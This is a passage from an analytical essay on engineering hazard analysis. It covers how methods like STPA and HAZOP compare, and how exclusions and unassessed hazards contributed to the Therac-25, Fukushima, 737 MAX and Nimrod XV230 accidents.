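Other comparisons also favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson, who developed STPA, and her colleagues applied it and a standard aviation process to the same aircraft wheel brakes. They reported that STPA identified hazards the standard process omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis for systems made up of several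 interacting systems with a lot of software. Functional hazard analysis starts from the ways a system's functions can fail. These comparisons are reasonable evidence that STPA helps analysts to think about software and interactions, but they do not measure the share of hazards it finds.

Counting entries does not show which method finds more hazards, because different methods list different kinds of thing. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) gathered 62 published analyses, about three quarters of which used FMEA. The number of hazards per analysis ranged from 7 to 594. Some of this variation came from the size of the subject, but the range was wide even for similar treatments. For radiosurgery, which delivers high doses of radiation to a small target, teams using FMEA listed between 99 and 409 failure modes. One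 team analysed radiosurgery with both FMEA and STPA, and listed 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe commands and 472 scenarios with STPA.

Hindmarsh and colleagues had hoped to compare results between studies but found too little overlap. They instead combined the failure modes that the studies rated as high risk and found 579 in the steps of a patient's treatment, about 317 of them different. A few came up many times, such as errors in the prescribed dose, which appeared 25 times. The low overlap is only weak evidence that individual teams missed hazards, because clinics use different equipment, each team set its own threshold for high risk, and some published only part of their lists.

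Researchers have also tried to automate the search. *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction* (1985), a Finnish study, found that a program that built fault trees identified some causes more accurately than a HAZOP but missed other deviations, mainly because its models of the plant's components were incomplete. The study concluded that nobody should rely on the program alone. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor looks back on more than 30 years of applying such techniques and notes that they have not replaced expensive manual analysis.

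### What another team or method adds

In nearly all these comparisons, a second analysis found hazards that the first had missed. Halfway through the military project, contractor 2's log was shorter than contractor 1's but included 11 hazards that contractor 1 had not listed. In the warfarin service, the HFMEA group found 42 risks that had no counterpart among the SWIFT group's 61. This is good evidence against assuming that one workshop finds every hazard. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, including some that start from past incidents.

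The evidence is much weaker on how to choose the second analysis. The military contractors used similar methods but had different staff and designs, while the two groups in the warfarin service differed in both people and method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner rotated their groups among the methods but never had two groups apply the same method to the same system, so they could not measure how much groups differ when using the same method. These results therefore don't show whether an engineer who can fund only one more workshop should bring in new people or a new method. The case for starting from something other than the first team's diagram rests mostly on the omitted doses and on the hazards that both workshops in the warfarin service missed.

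None of these results measures true coverage, because every reference set contains only hazards that somebody has found or that have already caused an incident. A hazard that no team thought of and that has not yet hurt anyone is left out of the total, which makes the score too high. Capture-recapture estimates how many such hazards there are, but only by assuming that they are as easy to find as the others. Researchers could plant hazards in a design and count how many a team finds. They would then know the true total of planted hazards, but these would include only the kinds the researchers had been able to think of.

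The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs for chemical companies, reports close agreement between teams. It says it had two equally expert teams analyse the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy does not give the number of sites or scenarios, and it has an interest in the method's reputation. If the figures are right and the teams were independent, the two together would have missed about one major scenario in 400.

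But the consultancy also says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. It says 70% to 80% of major accidents happen during these non-routine operations. Two teams that analysed only normal running could therefore agree on 95% of the major scenarios and both leave out the conditions in which most major accidents happen.

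## Known hazards left out by scope, boundaries and assumptions

HAZOP teams that analyse only normal running may know that plants are dangerous during start-up. Better searching does not help with a hazard that engineers know about but have decided to exclude.

Every analysis needs some limits of this kind. An engineer studying the warehouse trucks could go on to study the battery factory, the electricity grid and the lorries that deliver the pallets, and never finish. A scope statement lets the team finish and tells a reviewer what the team examined. The Civil Aviation Authority asks planners to set the scope at the start of a project, considering equipment, procedures and people. It also asks them to assess the interfaces with neighbouring systems in both directions, because the surroundings may not cope with the new system, which may also disturb them. A simple one-for-one replacement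 of equipment may need a narrower assessment, but the regulator warns that even then the new equipment can behave differently.

### Five ways to exclude a hazard

The table shows how the warehouse engineers could leave out hazards they know about.

| Form of exclusion | What the engineers might write | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The analysis starts when a truck leaves the charging bay | A battery fire during charging |
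| Cut-off | We ignore events rarer than once in 10,000 years | An earthquake that topples loaded racks |
| Assumption about people | Only trained staff enter the aisles | A visiting lorry driver looking for the toilet |
| Class of causes | We do not consider software errors | The traffic computer sending two trucks into one crossing |
| Another party's responsibility | The supplier answers for the strength of the racks | A rack that collapses after trucks have knocked it many times |

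The forms often overlap. The battery fire, for example, is both outside the boundary and left to the building's fire plan.

Small risks add up, so a cut-off can exclude a large total risk even though it looks the most objective of the five. If 200 hazards each occur just under once in 10,000 years, together they will produce an event about every 50 years. A cut-off based on probability alone also ignores severity. An event that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years causes an average of one death every ten years, which is ten times the rate for an event that kills one person every century.

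Leaving a class of causes out of the analysis has the same effect on the result as giving every cause in the class a probability of zero. Handing a hazard to another party is safe only if that party knows about it. The rack supplier, for example, may have calculated the strength of an undamaged rack and never have heard of the trucks. An assumption about people is a claim that they will behave in a certain way, and engineers can check it by watching them.

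### Therac-25: a class of causes

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. The X-ray mode used an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a target and a filter between it and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

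The Therac-20, an earlier model, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In March 1983 it analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, correspondence and US and Canadian government files, reproduces the assumptions in AECL's report. AECL wrote that testing had reduced programming errors and that "Any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." It also assumed that computer errors came only from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

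The tree nevertheless had boxes for computer errors. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, and justified neither. These figures apparently covered only hardware faults, but a reader who saw a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" could easily think it covered every cause. Allowing for even a small doubt about the software greatly increases the probability. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the program contained a relevant error, and one in 10,000 that such an error would take effect on a given occasion. The probability of selecting the wrong energy would then be one in ten million, 10,000 times AECL's figure.

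Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, suspected a faulty microswitch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the fault, but it redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Improving one part cannot remove more than that part's share of the total risk. If the switch had caused half the risk and software the other half, making the switch 100,000 times safer would have roughly halved the danger to patients.

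A hospital in Yakima, Washington, then reported a patient's unexplained burns. AECL replied in February 1986 that neither a machine malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the burns, and gave two pages of technical reasons. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine, partly because of the claimed improvement. In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses and later died. Fritz Hager, the physicist there, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. If she corrected the prescription quickly on the screen, the software could miss the change and the machine would then give a dose far above the prescribed one. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses.

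AECL's analysts knew that software errors might remain, and they stated in their report that the analysis excluded them. Three years later, AECL was telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her training had given her the same impression. Leveson and Turner note that the first analysis left out software although safety depended almost entirely on it. They warn that factors left out of an analysis because they are hard to quantify may matter more than those included.

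AECL later included software in its safety analysis, although it could not quantify software failures well. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes this second analysis, which treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If software started the problem, the analysts did not assume that software would also limit the harm. They gave software events a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a figure that Leveson and Turner find hard to justify for every type of error. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection gave little confidence in two of the functions, so AECL fitted interlocks for them that did not depend on the computer.

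### Fukushima Daiichi: a cut-off that the operator's own figures exceeded

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a chosen set of events, called its design basis, which excludes anything more severe. The design basis for Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's north-eastern coast, included a tsunami 3.1 metres above sea level. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), chose that height because waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached it at a nearby port.

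The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, investigated the accident with about 180 experts. Its report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), found that the designers had no historical records of tsunami heights at the site and no evidence of earthquakes directly offshore. They treated this lack of data as support for a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres. But if a great earthquake struck that stretch of coast once in 1,000 years on average, there would be about a three in four chance that 300 years of records contained none.

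TEPCO also did not consider that an earthquake as large as the one in Chile could happen close to the plant. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible either. At that stage, they were all underestimating the hazard rather than deliberately leaving out a known one.

TEPCO later reassessed the flood level with a method that Japanese experts had agreed on in 2002. The result was higher than the original figure, and the company took some protective measures. In 2008, it also calculated heights above 8.4 metres, and possibly above 10, from other data. One of these calculations used an earthquake model that a Japanese government research body had proposed in 2002. The IAEA found that these estimates were similar to the flood levels of March 2011. TEPCO carried out further evaluations but did not add any protection, and its 2010 safety assessment used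 5.7 metres as the maximum.

TEPCO describes the calculation based on the government body's model as a "trial calculation" for an internal investigation into how to handle that body's opinion. It says that in 2007 and 2008 it also checked its figure against estimates by Fukushima Prefecture and a wave source defined by neighbouring Ibaraki, and that neither gave a higher tsunami. This mixed evidence was a fair reason for further study, but a weaker one for leaving the plant unchanged in the meantime, because a tsunami as high as the larger estimate would have flooded several reactors at once.

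On 11 March 2011, waves of about 13 metres flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and swept away power lines. Three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted. An IAEA mission that year concluded that the designers had considered tsunamis, but that the plant did not have enough layers of protection against them. A hazard log for the plant could therefore have listed "tsunami" as closed, with a control beside it, while leaving out every wave higher than the control could stop.

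Japanese regulations did not require operators to reassess such hazards during a plant's life, although IAEA standards did. The IAEA also describes a basic assumption in Japan that the plants could withstand rare external events, which discouraged people from questioning it. The design height was in the plant's licensing documents, but the higher figures were in trial calculations, so someone relying on the licence would have had no reason to doubt the assumption.

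### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS would push the nose down again.

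Boeing had considered the hazard that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company rated this hazard as "major" for normal flight, meaning that it might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload. "Major" is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the rating determines how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training will be.

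Boeing based the rating on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised in training.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. The FAA had written in its guidance that "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce the forces. Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, as MCAS would have. Boeing told the NTSB that this test examined how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

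However, the cause affected what the pilots would see and hear. A false sensor reading could also set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure, so the pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left out the extra alerts.

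On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. False sensor data had activated MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few. Another crew had faced the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again, flew on and landed safely. The procedure Boeing relied on could therefore work, but not as quickly as Boeing had assumed.

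Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that added the signs of a false reading and instructions for pilots to use the existing procedure and leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing began work on a software change with more layers of protection. On 10 March 2019, before the aircraft had that software, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew appear to have turned the switches off, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again later, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

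The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. These findings were preliminary, and the NTSB said in a press release that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which other authorities were still investigating. It also reported that a joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. Such methods were still not common in certification in 2019.

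The evidence does not establish whether anyone at Boeing had thought of the combined alerts. If nobody had, the combination was an unidentified hazard. But Boeing knew that a crew might respond late, because it had written down the assumption that this would not happen.

### Tests of a legitimate exclusion

These failures had different causes, but the same five tests would have exposed the weakness in each exclusion:

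1. The safety case names the excluded hazard, or at least the class it belongs to.
2. The engineers give a reason for leaving it out, with evidence.
3. If the reason is that somebody else deals with the hazard, that party's analysis covers it and they have confirmed this.
4. The engineers narrow the top-level claim to match.
5. Somebody checks the assumption once the system is in use, and has the authority to act if it fails.

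A safety case can pass without the third test if the engineers do not rely on another party. Whoever accepts the remaining risk then has to accept the excluded hazard too, and can do so only if the top-level claim makes the exclusion clear.

| Test | Therac-25: software errors | Fukushima: a higher tsunami | 737 MAX: a late pilot response | Warehouse: battery fire while charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
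| Named | Yes, in the 1983 analysis | In part, as a design height | Yes, as an assumption about pilots | No, only implied by the boundary |
| Justified | Only by testing, with no evidence for the probabilities | By history at first, but the later estimates undermined this | By FAA guidance and incomplete simulator tests | No |
| Covered by others | No | No | Left to pilots, without a realistic test | Assumed, but nobody asked |
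| Claim narrowed | No, AECL called an overdose impossible | No | No | No |
| Checked in use | No, AECL kept looking for hardware faults | Recalculated, but without added protection | After the first crash, but the FAA still relied on pilots | No |

The Therac-25 passes only the first test. Writing down an exclusion is not enough if the people who use the system hear only the conclusion. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, point out that many safety reports are written to present a favourable picture of a site, and argue that these reports would be more credible if they included their assumptions and limitations. They recommend using Toulmin's model of argument to state them. AECL's claim would then have become "an overdose is very unlikely, provided that the software has no errors", and the hospital in Yakima would have known what to ask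 about.

The US Air Force passes such information to users systematically. Leveson and Turner describe how its space contractors must give operators a report on each system's accident risks, hazardous operations and operating limits, and keep an up-to-date failure history. They consider the programme impractical for commercial products, but suggest that governments could require manufacturers to provide similar information.

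Boeing's case is a warning about the second test, because a rule that permits an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true. The Civil Aviation Authority makes this distinction for airports, where the operator must identify any hazards a new obstruction introduces even if the obstruction is below the permitted height. The FAA let a manufacturer assume a correct response partly because the manufacturer also had to show that its warnings and controls were designed to minimise crew errors. Testing the pilots' response without the other warnings could not show this.

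TEPCO's recalculations show why the fifth test has to include action. The Civil Aviation Authority accepts that operators can confirm some assumptions only after a period of service, and says that extra protection may be needed in the meantime. On that principle, an operator with a disputed flood estimate would protect the backup generators before resolving the dispute.

The warehouse's safety argument would be easy to fix. The engineers would add the battery fire to the log as an excluded hazard and ask the author of the fire plan whether it covers fires in the charging bay. They would then change the top claim to "acceptably safe from leaving the charging bay until returning to it" and name the person who should receive reports of hot or swollen batteries. If the fire plan did not cover charging, the director would know before approving the trucks that nobody had dealt with the hazard.

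### Whether limited resources excuse a cut-off

Engineers who leave hazards out can argue that they have no choice, because time and money are limited and effort spent on remote possibilities is not available for likely ones. The Danish team that studied the distillation unit mostly ignored double failures for this reason, and their analysis was still useful. TEPCO could add that rebuilding its defences after every trial calculation would mean constant construction.

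These three cases are well known because the exclusions led to disasters. Engineers exclude hazards in every project, and most of those decisions probably do no harm, but nobody investigates the harmless ones. The cases therefore show how an exclusion can fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Every analysis does need a cut-off, but that does not justify any particular cut-off, or excuse failing to name an exclusion or narrow a claim, which takes a few sentences. The cost of analysis was also not the main obstacle in these cases. AECL had already built protective circuits into the Therac-20, TEPCO had done the calculation, and Boeing had pilots in a simulator. Acting on the analysis could have been expensive, especially for TEPCO, but expense bears on whether to accept a risk, and the people who accept it need to know that it exists.

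Engineers with limited resources also need to choose carefully which hazards to leave out. Suppose the warehouse company will tolerate one death in 10,000 years from the trucks, and allows a tenth of that risk for everything it leaves out. If the engineers exclude 50 potentially fatal hazards, each must cause, on average, no more than one death in five million years. They have no records to support that figure. They would depend on it less if they used controls that work whatever the cause, such as AECL's later interlocks or a fence between trucks and people.

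## Accidents from hazards that were missed or never assessed

The analyses of the Therac-25, the Fukushima plant and the 737 MAX each left something out. The analysts of the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), recorded the fire hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft in their hazard log, but did not assess it properly. The organisations responsible for the aircraft accepted the safety case anyway.

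### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230* (2025), a fire warning and a smoke warning came on almost together about 90 seconds later. Within three minutes the crew had sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warnings, a Harrier pilot reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led an independent review of the loss, said in a speech that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, which had started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

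The heat for the fire came from a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The Society of Petroleum Engineers notes that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment next to a fuel tank. Engineers called this compartment a dry bay because it was not supposed to contain fuel.

The military Board of Inquiry could not visit the crash site, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared, so it worked from witness interviews, the flight data recorder and a damaged tape. It concluded that fuel had escaped as refuelling was ending, either by overflowing from the main tank or leaking from a pipe coupling. The fuel then ran backwards and probably touched the hot pipe at a gap between two types of insulation.

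Haddon-Cave published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, which is available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he accepts the Board's conclusions and judges an overflow the most likely source of the fuel. He traces the danger to three changes to the design:

- the hot-air duct, fitted in about 1969;
- a branch duct to an extra air-conditioning pack, added in about 1979;
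- permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, added in about 1989.

Engineers who examine the fuel system and the hot-air system separately may find nothing wrong with either, because the danger comes from having both in one compartment. A zonal hazard analysis avoids this by examining the aircraft one compartment at a time. Guidance from the AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, recommends analysing the whole aircraft this way if it has been in service for some time or its use has changed.

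### Hazard H73

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

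Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. Some hazards had both labels, so between 40% and 70% had at least one. For many of these, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, had both labels.

The Nimrod's safety argument therefore failed because it wrongly assumed that every hazard in the log had an adequate control. A complete log would not have corrected that error. But the log may also have been incomplete, since Haddon-Cave treats the refuelling equipment as a further fire risk that a competent safety case would have identified. If H73 covered leaking couplings but not an overflow during refuelling, the analysts had listed the hazard but missed its most likely cause.

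### How the safety case was accepted

In 2004, BAE Systems presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings. Haddon-Cave's inquiry, which was not a court, found that the company gave the misleading impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Whatever the company intended, anyone who opened the reports could have counted the unfinished entries.

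The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work, although no one there had read any of the reports. The project team then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave calls the basis for these ratings inadequate, flawed and unrealistic.

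The manufacturer, the customer and an independent adviser had each nominally checked the safety case. But the customer and the adviser did not search for hazards themselves. They relied on the manufacturer's account of its own work, so their approval was almost no evidence that the work was sound. Repeated searches with the same checklist have the same problem to a lesser degree.

London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of disease. The plan gave physically impossible cooling times for meat and left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the butcher noticed neither fault. Noticing the omission would have taken a hazard analyst some imagination, but the officers could have checked the cooling times with a thermometer.

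### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as "archaeological" because the people writing it set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps.

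The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the aircraft had changed during that time. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old, so at most 12 of those years counted as experience with it. If the fleet lost an aircraft to this kind of fire once every 20 years on average, the chance of 12 years without a loss would be e^(−12/20), or about 55%. A clean record would therefore have been more likely than not, even with a fire risk that nobody would have accepted. The relevant experience was smaller still, because only flights with refuelling in the air could have revealed the overflow.

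The lack of fires also made the record look better than it was. JPT's *Risk management* lists fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused no alarm. A leak without a fire shows that fuel can escape, and it is reassuring about the risk of fire only if the fuel reached the duct and did not ignite.

In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the branch duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave says that this should have been a "wake up call". A forum post titled *Nimrod Information* quotes what appears to be the inquiry into that rupture. According to the quoted passage, the cause was corrosion that went undetected because the duct had no maintenance policy. The passage also reports that damaged seals caused fuel couplings to leak, and that the duct had no system to warn of hot-air leaks. If the quotation is genuine, the RAF had a report of hot air damaging the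 fuel system before the safety case was complete.

### Hazards that others had already documented

A company's analysis can miss a hazard that chemists had described in print years earlier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions. In a typical case, a reaction releases heat faster than the equipment can remove it, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the vessel bursts or the contents catch fire.

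The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, studied 167 serious incidents that occurred between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 killed a total of 108 people, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. chemical safety board* (2002). That is about eight incidents and five deaths a year. The Board's *Incident Data* (2003) reports that the incidents also caused hundreds of millions of dollars in property damage.

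*CSB Study & Report* (2004), a set of slides from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, summarises the Chemical Safety Board's finding that in over 90% of the incidents, the information needed to prevent the accident was documented and publicly available. The Board also found that some companies made too little use of published data on how chemicals react, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards*.

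The 90% figure is good evidence that most of these hazards were already known to science, but it does not show how many were missing from the companies' own analyses. A company might have logged the violent reaction between two chemicals as a hazard and still had an accident because the valve separating them was faulty. A literature search could therefore have added something to the company's list in well under 90% of the accidents.

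It is also much easier to find a documented reaction after an accident, because investigators know which chemicals met and have to look up only one reaction. A plant that handles 200 substances has 19,900 possible pairs, even without considering temperature, contamination or mixtures of three. Engineers can rule out most pairs because the substances never come near each other, but to do so they need to know accurately where everything in the plant can flow. Most of the work in finding such a hazard may be in working out which published reactions could happen in a particular plant's pipes.

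Regulation gave companies little help in finding these hazards. Over half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the Environmental Protection Agency's process safety rules covered. OSHA's standard relied on a limited list of individually reactive chemicals, so it did not cover chemicals that are harmless alone but react dangerously when mixed. A company could comply with the standard without looking for such combinations.

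### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Some hazards may be in neither the company's log nor the scientific literature. The sociologist John Downer argues that certain accidents are unavoidable for this reason. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost a large section of its cabin roof at about 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, killing her. The pilots landed on Maui, and everyone else on board survived.

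The Aloha aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights. The fuselage stretched slightly each time the cabin was pressurised, and repeated stretching eventually cracks metal. Boeing had anticipated cracks and designed the fuselage so that one would stop at a reinforcing strap and open a small flap in the skin, letting the air escape gradually. It had also pressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times in a test. But on this aircraft, the glue in a joint between skin panels had failed, and many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets. The cracks joined up, and the roof tore away before any flap could release the pressure.

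Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an epistemic accident, in which a technical belief turns out to be wrong although engineers had good reasons to hold it. He challenges the idea that every failure reveals an error that somebody could in principle have foreseen. Every test differs in some way from real use, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Boeing's test section, for example, had not spent 19 years in warm, salty air.

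Downer's argument draws on the sociology of scientific knowledge, which studies how scientists come to accept claims as facts. In *737-Cabriolet*, the journal version of the paper, he objects to the assumption that technological knowledge is objectively knowable. His point about safety needs only the weaker claim that people act on theories which may be mistaken. The safety engineer Matthew Squair expresses this claim in a mailing list message, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* (2014), where he says that knowledge depends on theories and assumptions as much as on facts, and that theories are sometimes not quite good enough.

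If Downer is right, engineers can never be certain of the completeness premise, however careful they are. In the earlier formula, a search based on a mistaken theory has a detection probability near zero for any hazard that the theory rules out.

### Objections to epistemic accidents

The Aloha accident is a doubtful example of a missed hazard, because Boeing and the FAA already knew that the fuselage joints could come apart and crack. Boeing had issued a bulletin the year before proposing inspections of these joints, and the NTSB criticised the FAA for ordering only some of them. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the airline's maintenance programme, under which inspectors had not detected the failed glue and the cracks.

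Downer can reply that knowing about cracks is different from knowing that they could tear off the roof. While engineers believed that a crack would open a harmless flap, a missed inspection seemed minor. This defence is plausible for the design assumption, but it does not explain the whole accident, because better inspections would have found the cracks whether or not the inspectors understood how bad the result could be. The accident resulted from both Boeing's wrong belief and the poor maintenance of that aircraft.

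Another objection is that companies could use the idea as an excuse, since any manufacturer can claim after an accident that its beliefs were reasonable at the time. Downer applies the idea more selectively. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes the loss of a panel from a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 as the result of a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance. The distinction still depends on somebody judging which beliefs were reasonable when they already know about the accident.

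The idea is also hard to use before an accident. One reader in the forum thread *Anatomy of a Disaster* doubted how useful it was, and engineers cannot log a hazard as "epistemic" without having thought of it. They can, however, write down the beliefs their analysis depends on, such as "a crack will stop at the strap", which somebody can test on old aircraft. People can then check a mistaken belief even though the hazard it conceals is not in the log.

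Airliners provide evidence on how often such accidents happen. According to Penguin Random House, Downer's later book *Rational Accidents* argues that, given the limits of tests and models, the near-perfect reliability people require of the most dangerous technologies should be impossible to achieve. Civil aviation has nevertheless come close. This may be partly because manufacturers change airliners slowly and learn from millions of flights, so they discover their remaining false beliefs one at a time.

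### The effect of hindsight

After an accident, people tend to think they would have seen it coming. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it considerably more likely than those he didn't tell the outcome. In his later experiments, the effect persisted even when he asked people to ignore what they knew.

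Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the loss of XV230 "an accident waiting to happen". The same description fits many possible accidents on every aircraft with a long list of open hazards, and most of those accidents never happen.

Suppose the warehouse staff send the safety engineer 300 concerns in a year, including a note from the night cleaner that trucks stopped across an aisle during an alarm test. The engineer has time to investigate perhaps 30. If he chooses at random, he has a one in ten chance of picking the cleaner's note. After a fire, investigators will find it within an hour because they know what to look for. A fair investigator therefore asks whether a sensible way of choosing, applied without knowledge of the fire, would have selected the note. A method that put concerns about escape routes first probably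 would have.

H73 passes this test easily, because the outcome would be catastrophic and nobody had rated or finished assessing it. Assessors who started with what could destroy the aircraft, or who rated every hazard before approval, would have picked out H73 without any knowledge of the accident. Much of the criticism does not depend on H73, because approving a safety case with 40% of its hazards open would have been wrong in 2005 even if XV230 had landed safely.

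Other parts of the verdict are more vulnerable to hindsight bias. Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. The most likely source of the fuel became clear only from evidence that emerged after the Board of Inquiry's work, so analysts in 2004 might well have missed the overflow. They would still have had reason to insulate the duct fully or stop using it, since either measure would help wherever the fuel came from.

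An investigator's choice of starting point can also be disputed. The website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* accuses Haddon-Cave of dating the failures from 1998 and disregarding earlier audits that recorded them. A committed critic wrote the site, but dated documents can settle the complaint.

### Missed or ignored

A missed hazard is one that was never identified. A hazard was ignored if somebody responsible for the analysis knew about it, had reason to think it serious and could have acted, but did not. Memories collected after an accident are poor evidence of whether a hazard was missed or ignored, because witnesses know the outcome and may fear blame. Documents written before the accident are better evidence, although each kind of document supports only a limited conclusion.

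| Document dated before the accident | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published research or accident report | Engineers could have found the hazard | Whether anyone responsible had read it |
| Report from staff | Somebody in the organisation knew | Whether it reached the analysts |
| Log entry with a date and author | The analysts had identified the hazard | Whether they understood how serious it was |
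| Risk rating with written reasons | Somebody had assessed it | Whether the reasons were honest or competent |
| Test or calculation showing that a control would fail | Its authors knew that the protection was inadequate | Whether the decision-makers saw it |
| Minutes rejecting or postponing a control | The decision-makers knew and chose not to act | Whether the choice was reasonable at the time |

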